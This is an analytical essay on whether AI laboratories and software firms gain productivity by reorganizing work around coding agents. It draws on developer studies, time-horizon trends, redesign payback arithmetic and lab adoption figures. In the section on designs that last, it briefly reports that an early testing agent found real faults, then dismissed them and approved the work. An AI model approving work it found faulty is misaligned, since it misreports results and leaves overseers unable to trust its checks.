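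The second part looks like the slow learning that economists saw with computers, but the evidence for that is weak. When the researchers grouped developers by time since they started, the average gain was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. Most of the gain came within the first month. It depended much more on how heavily people used AI than on how long they had used it. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Heavy use may have caused the higher output, but a developer with more to build will also write more code with AI. He and colleagues therefore trust the direction of this effect more than its size. Two other statistical methods, designed for cases where people adopt at different times, gave average effects of adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

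Older code seems to have limited what developers gained from AI, much as older buildings limited the gains from electric motors. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Reviewing changed more than any other part of the work. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

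| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers did not have to undo changes more often, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. These coarse measures of quality would miss code that works today but is hard to change next year, as well as the loss of what developers used to learn by reading each other's work.

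This switch to automated review is the clearest reorganization in the study, but the study cannot measure its effect. It reached everyone at about the same time, so comparing colleagues cancels out its effect along with that of every other company-wide change. Dividing the total increase, a factor of 2.09, by the factor of 1.46 attributed to each developer's own use of AI leaves a factor of about 1.4. Automated review, better models, and pressure from the target may each explain some of that.

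The researchers also looked for an extra gain among AI users after each of three major model releases and found none. But by the last release only 36 developers still worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose 1.7 times. The later gains therefore cost much more than the earlier ones, though the spending was still small next to an engineer's salary.

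### From more code to more software

A company can merge twice as many pull requests without finishing twice as much software. He et al. had no records of completed projects, but Chen and Stratton had them for the 718 companies in their study of review bottlenecks. Their data cover about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted late or not at all, reasoning that timing often depended on legal approval, security checks and pilots rather than on how fast the company was growing.

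AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, raised the number of lines written by 12%, although that estimate was not statistically significant. Agents raised the number of lines by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in how many planned pieces of work companies finished and put into use, and could rule out an increase larger than 12% for agents. The finished pieces did not appear to get bigger either, based on a model that predicted how long each should take. Employment also did not clearly change.

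These effects are much smaller than those at the company with the doubling target. Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a company adopting the tools, so their averages include employees who hardly used them. The company that He and colleagues studied was unusually keen on AI and paid for as much of it as its employees wanted. Its results are probably closer to the most a software firm could have gained at the time than to what a typical firm gained.

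Better tools might eventually close the gap between code and finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. The first completed lines as people typed, the second used agents that worked alongside a developer, and the third used agents that worked alone until they finished a task. The economists matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately.

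The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, was 40% higher with the first generation, 140% higher with the first two and 180% higher with all three. The combined effect of all three shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing software, as the table shows.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
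| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of releases may understate the gain, because a developer can put more into each one. The economists therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or good apps may not have reached many users.

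Demirer and colleagues calculate that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. That is below the 0.5 that Benjamin Jones considers typical in research, which is also the minimum Kwa inferred from code output at Anthropic. If coding takes up half the week and becomes eight times faster, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.25 in the uplift formula reduces the uplift from 2.18 to 1.95. Kwa's estimate may be higher because Anthropic has reorganized its reviews more thoroughly than the average GitHub developer, which would make AI's output easier to use. Alternatively, more of Anthropic's extra code may be worth little, in which case Kwa's minimum is too high.

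An elasticity estimated this way reflects how developers worked between 2022 and 2026, mostly on public projects where people still reviewed the code. The elasticity would probably rise if firms found a reliable way to skip some of that review. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect AI to ease such bottlenecks as it improves.

### How organizations use ChatGPT

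Outside software, most of the evidence is about how much people use AI, not what they produce with it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organizations. All of the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The amount of text that ChatGPT produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Even among organizations that already had the product by June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold.

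The researchers also examined over 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations, all sent six months after the organization adopted ChatGPT. People in many kinds of jobs used it, and those early in their careers used it most. Writing, communication and summarizing information were the most common tasks. American public companies that bought it were larger than those that did not, and spent more on research. A simple comparison of the two groups' profits would be misleading, because the groups already differed before the buyers had ChatGPT.

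None of this shows whether the organizations had redesigned their work. Someone who asks for longer reports uses more text without changing anything else, and an employee who drafts the same memo faster may still wait a week for approval. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue that most organizations still use AI to speed up tasks inside workflows designed before it existed. In their view, established firms have the money to rebuild but must meet short-term revenue targets, while new firms have more reason to rebuild but less money. They see coding as one of the first areas where people have begun to rebuild the work itself. The paper supports its argument with examples but no measurements.

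### Developers who will not work without AI

Dubach recounts an early-2025 experiment in which METR randomly decided, for each of 246 real tasks, whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down. The result is a poor guide to today's tools, which can do far more of the work alone.

METR repeated the experiment with newer models and found that AI now sped developers up. But its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for two reasons, both due to changes in how developers work.

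First, some developers refused to take part, while others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but doesn't speed up the others. All ten then take 25 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.6. If the developer holds back three of the five faster tasks, the remaining seven take 22 hours instead of 28, and the measured speedup is only 1.27.

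The second reason is that many developers now run several agents at once. Suppose a task takes an hour and a half by hand and two hours with an agent. An experiment that times each task will show a slowdown. But a developer who supervises three agents finishes three tasks in those two hours, which would have taken four and a half by hand, so the true speedup is 2.25. Timing each task separately made sense when people did one task at a time, but it misses more of the benefit as developers reorganize their work around agents.

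Both problems will probably get worse. Soon few skilled developers may be willing to spend weeks without AI, and those who are may be the ones who gain least from it. Even if METR could pay everyone enough to take part, developers used to working with agents might be slower without them than they were before AI, because they are out of practice or have arranged their projects to suit the agents. The experiment would then measure the slowdown from losing AI, which can be larger than the speedup from adopting it.

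### Separating reorganization from better tools

Of these studies, only the startup experiment held the tools fixed while changing what firms knew about reorganizing.

| Study | What differed between the groups or periods | What prevents it from isolating reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Workshops on how firms reorganized | The workshops also promoted AI in products |
| He and colleagues | Each developer's use of AI | New models and automated review reached everyone together |
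| Chen and Stratton | When companies adopted AI tools | No record of which companies redesigned their work |
| Demirer and colleagues | Which generation of tools developers used | Better tools and new ways of working arrived together |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Time since adoption, and type of worker | No measure of productivity |
| METR | Whether developers could use AI on a task | Developers did not have to change how they worked |

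Even the startup experiment measures the effect of teaching founders about reorganization, not the effect of reorganizing. Some founders in the control group must have reorganized without the workshops, and some in the treatment group probably changed nothing. The startups that reorganized only because of the workshops may therefore have gained more from reorganizing than the average difference between the groups.

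To find out whether a better model is worth more to a team that has reorganized, researchers would need to compare four groups, as in the earlier table of old and new computers in old and new organizations. Some teams would get a better model, some would get help redesigning their work, some would get both, and some would get neither. METR's pilot compared an older and a newer model while keeping the task the same. Kim and colleagues changed what founders knew without changing their tools. Nobody seems to have done both at once. A company with a few dozen similar teams could try it, although the teams with the older model would have to keep it long enough for the redesign to take effect.

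## Redesigning work when the tools change every few months

Redesigning a workflow takes up-front effort, and a better AI model can make the new workflow obsolete before its benefits outweigh that effort. Factory owners hardly faced this problem with electric motors, because a factory laid out for electric motors could run for decades. A laboratory that reorganizes around one generation of AI agents may find within months that the next generation works best in a different arrangement, or no longer needs the support the laboratory built for the earlier one.

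### How quickly AI models improve

METR tracks the pace of AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model would complete on half its attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for eight hours.

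*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now have one of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

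The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This difference affects comparisons with older models more than the recent trend, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time above half an hour.

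Progress on everyday research may be slower. METR's older tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If everyday research follows these figures, laboratory workflows will stay useful for longer than the 3.6-month doubling time suggests.

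A doubling doesn't necessarily make a workflow obsolete. If a better model speeds up the old and redesigned workflows equally, the redesign keeps its advantage. It loses it when the new model does just as well in the old workflow, or when a third arrangement becomes better than both. In the chaining model, the redesign can lose its advantage after a small improvement or only after a large one.

### When a redesign pays for itself

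Suppose a team stops its normal work for c months to redesign its workflow. Its output is then higher by a fraction g until the redesign becomes obsolete, T months after the team began. If the team used to produce one unit a month, its average output over the T months is

average output = (1 + g)(T − c)/T

The redesign breaks even when this average equals 1, which happens at

T = c(1 + g)/g

If the redesign takes half a month and raises output by 25%, it breaks even after 2.5 months. The last column of the table covers a later redesign that reuses half of the previous one and so takes a quarter of a month.

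| Months until obsolete | Average output, nothing reused | Average output, half reused |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

Reuse matters most when tools change quickly. It turns a 6% loss into a 9% gain when work is redesigned every two months, but adds only about two percentage points when work is redesigned once a year.

Factory owners had time for much slower redesigns. If an owner had closed a plant for a year to rebuild it and then produced 25% more, the plant would have made up the lost output within five years of closing, a small part of the building's life. The average depends only on the ratio of c to T, so a laboratory whose tools change ten times as often does equally well if it can redesign its work ten times as fast. If it can't, it may do better to keep its old workflow, in which case a static bottleneck estimate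 that assumes an unchanged workflow will be closer to the truth.

The gain g has to be measured against the old workflow with the same model. METR's pilot found a large speedup from a newer model alone, so a team that changed its model and its workflow in the same month could easily credit the redesign with a gain that came from the model.

Part of the gain can also remain after the model is replaced. Suppose a new model ends most of the 25% gain after two months, but the tests the team wrote still raise output by 10%. The team is then an eighth of a month's output behind, which it makes up in another five or six weeks.

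### Whether to wait for the next model

In a post about its harnesses for long-running agents, Anthropic notes that developers can sometimes wait for the next model and "see certain problems solve themselves". Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much work the redesign takes and how likely it is to become obsolete soon.

Suppose the team in the example doesn't know whether its redesign would last two months or 12, but will find out after two. If it redesigns now and a new model makes the work obsolete early, it loses an eighth of a month's output. If it waits and no such model appears, it misses two months of a 25% gain, or half a month's output. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of early obsolescence is above 80%. If the redesign instead takes a month and a half, the team loses almost 1.4 months' output when the work becomes obsolete early, and waiting is better whenever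 the chance of that is above about 27%. A team can reasonably make small changes even when it is very unsure how long they will last, but it should be more careful with large ones.

Skill with the current tools is another reason not to switch. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model a person who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Productivity with each technology has a limit, so the person can keep improving only by moving to better ones. Each switch makes some of their expertise useless, and they lose more of it when the new technology is a bigger leap. Someone who is very good with the old technology may rationally stay with it, while a less skilled person switches and eventually overtakes them.

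Suppose a new tool is 20% better than the old one, but people who switch get only 70% of its potential at first. Their output is then 0.84, where 1 is the old tool's full potential. That is an immediate gain for a team that was getting 60% out of the old tool, but the output of a team that was getting 95% falls from 0.95 to 0.84. If the second team improves steadily and gets 95% out of the new tool after four months, it takes about three months to make up for the output it lost. It should not switch if it expects to start over with another tool before then.

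This theory probably applies less to new models than to new ways of working. People instruct a new model much as they did the old one, and participants in METR's pilot benefited from the newer model within a single eight-hour task. Moving from writing code to supervising several agents is a bigger change. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, says that using agents well takes "every inch" of his 25 years' experience as a software engineer, and that running four at once leaves him exhausted by 11 in the morning.

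### Repeated slumps and booms

Economists have also modeled what happens to a whole economy when new technologies keep arriving. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994) assume that a new general-purpose technology has little effect until firms have invested in enough complementary inputs, such as machine tools suited to electric motors. While firms make these investments, output and productivity grow slowly or fall. Growth then speeds up until the next technology starts the cycle again. Their *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996) models industries adopting the technology one after another, which produces a series of such cycles followed by a period of sustained growth.

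Firms could spend years preparing for gains that never came if each new technology arrived while they were still investing in the last one. This problem applies more to a change such as steam to electricity than to successive AI model releases. A new model is usually a better version of the same technology, and much of what a laboratory built for its predecessor still works. A laboratory could still have the problem if everything it built depended on the quirks of one model.

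In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) point out that the makers of a technology and its users depend on each other's plans. If each side has trouble forecasting what the other will develop, both may progress more slowly. A company that doesn't know what the next model will be good at may put off a useful redesign or build something it soon has to throw away.

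### Scaffolding that became obsolete

AI developers already face this problem with harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages the information it works with and limits what it can do. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish long jobs too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once. Anthropic's engineers got around this by clearing the text and starting a fresh agent with a file that described the work so far. These resets added cost, delay and complexity. Opus 4.5 did not have the problem, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight". METR had measured Sonnet 4.5 by the end of September 2025 and Willison dates Opus 4.5 to November,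 so the resets became unnecessary after about two months.

An engineer at Anthropic also built a harness in which one agent planned an application, a second wrote it one feature at a time, and a third tested each feature. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer found that it could build an application for over two hours without dividing the work into features, so the engineer dropped that step and had the third agent test the application only once it was complete. METR published a time horizon for Opus 4.6 on February 20, 2026, so the feature-by-feature design lasted about three months.

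Removing the obsolete parts also took work. The engineer first cut the harness back radically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time and checked the effect. The payback model leaves out this work, so a short-lived redesign can take more effort than it appears to.

An old harness can limit how well a better model performs. Many harnesses return the full result of every tool call to the model, even when it needs only a small part. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter those results, its accuracy on a web search test rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. A laboratory that never revisited its harness would have missed this gain and might have concluded the new model was disappointing.

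These examples show that parts of a design can become obsolete within months, but they all come from engineers at one company, Anthropic, who chose which cases to describe. They don't show what share of the work usually survives a change of AI model, which is an input to the payback model. Anthropic also sells the AI models, so it has some interest in telling customers that a newer one will let them simplify.

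### Designs that last

Some designs do little for the current model but help a later one. For example, when an agent runs out of room for text, it can summarize its earlier work and continue from the summary. On one web-search test, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much summarizing Anthropic allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models were also better in other ways, so the summaries can't explain the whole improvement. But a team that tested summarizing only on Sonnet 4.5 would have had good reason to drop it.

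General tools have lasted longer than specialized ones. In late 2024, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only a text editor and a command line, which runs programs from typed instructions. Claude Code still relied on the same two tools in April 2026, and several generations of models had become better at using them.

Developers can also build systems in which one part can be replaced without disturbing the others. In Managed Agents, a service for running agents, Anthropic separated the record of everything an agent has done from the harness and from the computer on which the agent runs its code. The engineers compare this to operating systems, where the same command reads a file from a 1970s disk or a modern drive. They keep the full record because they can't predict which parts of it future models will need. The new design also cut the typical wait for an agent's first output by roughly 60%.

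In a research lab, tests, documentation and automatic checks are probably among the safest investments. A test that compares a result with a known answer works whichever model produced the result, and a note on how people collected a dataset will help the next model too. These still need some upkeep. The engineer who dropped the feature-by-feature design kept the testing agent because it caught faults such as a recording button that didn't record anything. But the extra testing had become a waste of time on jobs that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone.

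Good checks also take effort to build. Early versions of the testing agent found real faults but then dismissed them and approved the work, and the engineer needed several rounds of changes to fix this. Willison can now produce software with thorough tests and documentation in about an hour, but he doesn't fully trust it until someone has used it for a while. Hundreds of agent-written tests may therefore have less lasting value than a laboratory would expect from their number.

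### Overlapping J-curves

A laboratory that redesigns its work every few months may start a new J-curve before the last one has finished. Suppose a redesign raises monthly output from 100 units to 125. The laboratory then moves 20% of its people to work on the next redesign, and output falls back to 100. Someone who compared output now with output before the first redesign would conclude that the first redesign had achieved nothing.

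Better models can hide a loss in the same way. Suppose a new model would raise output from 100 to 140 units a month with the old workflow, but the laboratory also puts 20% of its people on a redesign that never helps. Output rises to 112, and managers may think the redesign is working, although output would be 28 units a month higher without it. If teams redesign their work at different times, the laboratory's total output may never dip, even though at least one team's output is always down.

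A laboratory could separate these effects by giving some teams the new model but keeping them on the old workflow. But if a new model arrives every two months, both workflows may change again before the laboratory has an answer.

### When agents do the redesigning

Agents could make redesigns worthwhile more often by building the software that the redesigns require. Willison says a job that experience suggests would take two weeks might now take 20 minutes. If every part of a redesign became that much faster, its benefits would outweigh the time spent on it almost immediately.

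But people also have to choose a design, test it and get used to working with it. If these steps take half of the half-month in the earlier example, instantaneous building cuts the total only to a quarter of a month, and the redesign breaks even after 1.25 months instead of 2.5. Willison often builds three prototypes of a feature where there used to be time for one, but isn't sure how to prove which is best. Comparing three workflows would be even harder, since a team might have to use each for weeks to find its faults.

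Better agents may also shorten the useful life of each redesign. If a new generation of agents halves both the time a redesign takes and the time it lasts, average output stays the same. The laboratory gains only if the time a redesign takes shrinks by a larger proportion than the time it lasts, or if more of each redesign carries over to the next.

Agents do not yet seem good at designing checks that would carry over when the tools change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. Designing a test for an AI system is harder than writing one for a piece of code, so agents may still be able to produce many of a laboratory's routine checks. People would then have to design the rest, such as checks of whether an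 experiment answers its intended question.

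## Whether AI laboratories adjust faster than other firms

AI laboratories have fewer obstacles to redesigning their work than factory owners had in 1900. The table compares the main causes of delay in the historical cases with conditions at an AI laboratory.

| What delayed earlier firms | An AI laboratory's position |
|---|---|
| Owners had working buildings, shafts and engines | Most of the work is in software, which people can rearrange without closing anything |
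| Electric power was expensive or unavailable | Staff get new models early and can use them heavily |
| Machine tools were not designed for motors | Staff can change the tools or ask the colleagues who make them |
| Few people knew how to plan a new layout | Many employees know the models well and share what works |
| Profitable old plants could carry on unchanged | Rivals keep releasing better models |

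The largest advantage is probably that experiments are cheap. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that people can try a new way of working with agents at fairly low cost, without rebuilding a plant. The researchers all worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors, and they describe the company as an unusually favorable place for agents.

A research laboratory can also tolerate more mistakes than a bank or a hospital. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that unreliable code is not catastrophic for much AI research, because people usually run experiments in small, fairly self-contained projects. A laboratory can therefore hand some work to agents before they are reliable enough for most other firms.

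Old code is the laboratories' equivalent of old plant. In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) studied the "to-do" notes that programmers at Google leave in code and often forget to delete after fixing the problem. People skim past these notes, but agents may act on them. Agents came across such distractions in about 13% of sessions. The distractions waste time and computing power and, at worst, lead the agent to write incorrect code. Younger companies have less old code, but their agents are adding to it quickly.

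Competition could speed up or delay workflow redesign. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* describes a sharp acceleration in product releases at Google's main AI laboratory. A team under pressure to release quickly has a strong reason to use agents, but it may also put off any redesign that would slow it down for a month.

Having few layers of management may also help. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced the previous employers of AI workers at 3,502 American public companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies sold more with the same inputs if they had hired these workers from firms with flat hierarchies or firms that ran many prototypes and controlled experiments. Hiring them from other firms brought little benefit. The economists think flat, experimental firms produce generalists who can apply AI to more parts of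 a business.

Hiring from firms that were twice as flat was associated with only about 0.5% more sales. The economists measured flatness as the number of employees per level of management, so a firm could count as flat just because it was large. They also measured what workers brought to their next employer rather than how quickly their previous one had adjusted, so the study is only indirect evidence about laboratories.

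### Adopting agents and reorganizing around them

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups that used Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The table gives their results for June 2026. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| Measure | OpenAI staff | Outside organizations | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who used Codex recently | Almost all | 17.3% | Under 1% |
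| Codex's share of tokens produced by Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

All three groups could use Codex, so the quality of the tool cannot explain most of the gap. Johnston and colleagues attribute it to differences in factors such as access to files, workers' skills, managers' expectations and ways of reviewing the results.

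Codex's share of tokens shows only that people have switched tools. Running several agents at once is closer to reorganization, because the user has to divide, track and review the work. At OpenAI, 28.6% of users ran five or more agents at once at some point in the week. But the median employee had agents running for only 2.5 hours a day, while the heaviest 1% of users had several agents running for a combined total of about 71 hours a day.

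In outside organizations, a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the activity. Codex produces 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens there, but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. An engineer who works through agents may still have to wait for colleagues who do not.

OpenAI changed quickly. According to its paper *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's average engineer had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, eight months after the tool's first release. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026. Codex's share of tokens in such departments reached about 20% by early April and rose to about 75% within a month.

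Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described December 2025 as a turning point. In his view, models went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%, and "you absolutely need to retool your workflow around these AIs" (The Next Web, *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*).

These sudden changes fit the chaining model, in which a small improvement in AI can make a different arrangement of work worthwhile. But OpenAI also ran training sessions during those months to get staff to use Codex. The Next Web points out that near-universal use at a company that sells the product is not the same as organic demand.

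Johnston and colleagues found that outside organizations in June 2026 used Codex much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, which put them roughly six months to a year behind. Most firms are probably further behind, because the organizations studied were paying OpenAI customers. Firms may also fall short of OpenAI's level of use if they have to limit spending or restrict what agents can access.

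There are some signs that agents have removed hand-offs at OpenAI. More than a quarter of the Codex work by its business staff was engineering or coding, some of which they would presumably have asked an engineer to do before. But the study did not measure whether projects finished sooner. The median researcher at OpenAI generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but that is a very poor guide to how much more research they did.

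Epoch AI studied OpenAI's output from outside the company, using code changes contributed to Codex. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor made changes that would have taken more than 24 hours by these estimates. The estimates are better evidence of higher output than token counts are, though some of the changes may not have been worth making without AI.

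### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code was released in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. American factories, by comparison, took about 30 years to go from under 5% electric power to 78%.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and Kwa put the gain to researchers at about 2.5 times. Code output per person was flat until 2025 and then rose, with no sign of a dip. However, this measure counts new tooling as output, so it could hide a dip in research.

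Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded.

As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, just as it did at the ordinary companies Chen and Stratton studied. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. When the company tried the reviewer on old changes, it found the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the result is a good reason to add automated review, but it does not show how many bugs would get through if nobody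 else checked the code.

Choosing what to work on has become another bottleneck. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In one safety project, agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

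Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026.

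At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. On these figures, always following the model would lead to a better choice more than half the time only if over about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. Anthropic's researchers presumably make fewer poor decisions than that, so it still makes sense for them to choose the direction.

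Reorganizing has also had some less visible drawbacks. One employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favors, such as help with a script. Claude is faster, the employee said, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Another said that when everything breaks, they realize they no longer know what they have been doing. The older factories that lost productivity after adopting AI had also dropped routines that kept workers informed. Anthropic has not reported whether losing this contact has slowed its research.

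### Differences between laboratories

Google's figures give reason not to use AI's share of code as a measure of how far a laboratory has reorganized. AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers now supervised teams of agents. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that agents and developers completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier.

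Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists as a main finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. METR, by contrast, attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. The two companies have similar shares of AI-written code, though Google's figure covers the whole company, including many teams that do no AI research. The two assessments may also have used different standards for what counts as acceleration.

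In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic was getting a larger engineering speedup than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. Greenblatt thought Anthropic had better internal models for engineering and an organization better adapted to using them, while DeepMind was probably behind on both. These guesses predate Gemini 4, but if they were roughly right, working at the frontier of AI does not guarantee that a company will adjust quickly.

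Early access to a company's own models is also less of an advantage if a rival's models are better. The Decoder cites a report that some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code. Greenblatt thought DeepMind's speedup could be much larger than expected if most of its staff were using Anthropic's models.

### The case for slow adaptation

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects organizations to take decades to adapt to AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, he divides the process into four stages. Models improve, companies build products with them, people begin to use the products, and finally organizations change their structure. He thinks the last stage took about 40 years with electricity and has barely started with AI, even in software engineering.

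One of his reasons is that writing and debugging code was originally only about a third of software engineering. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks both may be growing. By Amdahl's formula, even instantaneous coding would speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1.5.

Another reason is reliability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and detecting their own failures, improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that fails unpredictably needs checking every time, even if it usually succeeds.

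Narayanan's timescale depends partly on what he counts as adaptation. His example is software companies disappearing because every team builds its own programs. By that standard, an OpenAI engineer who supervises five agents is still an early adopter. But a laboratory's own research can speed up before the whole industry changes. Some other barriers he mentions, such as regulation and fitting AI into customers' systems, matter much less for internal experiments than for selling a product.

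Reliability, unwritten expertise and the time people spend adjusting matter inside a laboratory too. Narayanan says he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working, which would be a quarter of a 40-hour week. Researchers at a laboratory may need less time because their colleagues can show them what works, but they also have to keep up with new models.

Narayanan makes an exception if the future breaks with past experience, for example if AI systems build their own successors. He expects that such systems could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because a program can measure those improvements. He doubts that they would soon match human creativity, which is hard to test, and he does not think they would quickly transform the economy. A drug, for example, would still need years of clinical trials. AI research could therefore speed up sharply while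 most other organizations take decades to adapt.

### Dividing research among many agents

If agents took over most of the research, a laboratory would depend less on how quickly people change their habits, but it would still have to divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps researchers split up a problem, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example.

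Two factories can produce twice as many goods by doing the same thing, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced little more than one. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore models research as

effective research = the smaller of R and P

Here R is the amount of research labor and other resources available, and P is the amount that parallelization technology can use at once. If a laboratory can coordinate up to 1,000 agents, increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 doubles its effective research, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds nothing until the laboratory finds a better way to coordinate them.

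Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a project needs three training runs of three days each, and each run depends on the result of the one before. With ten times as many chips, the laboratory could run ten such projects side by side, but none would finish in under nine days.

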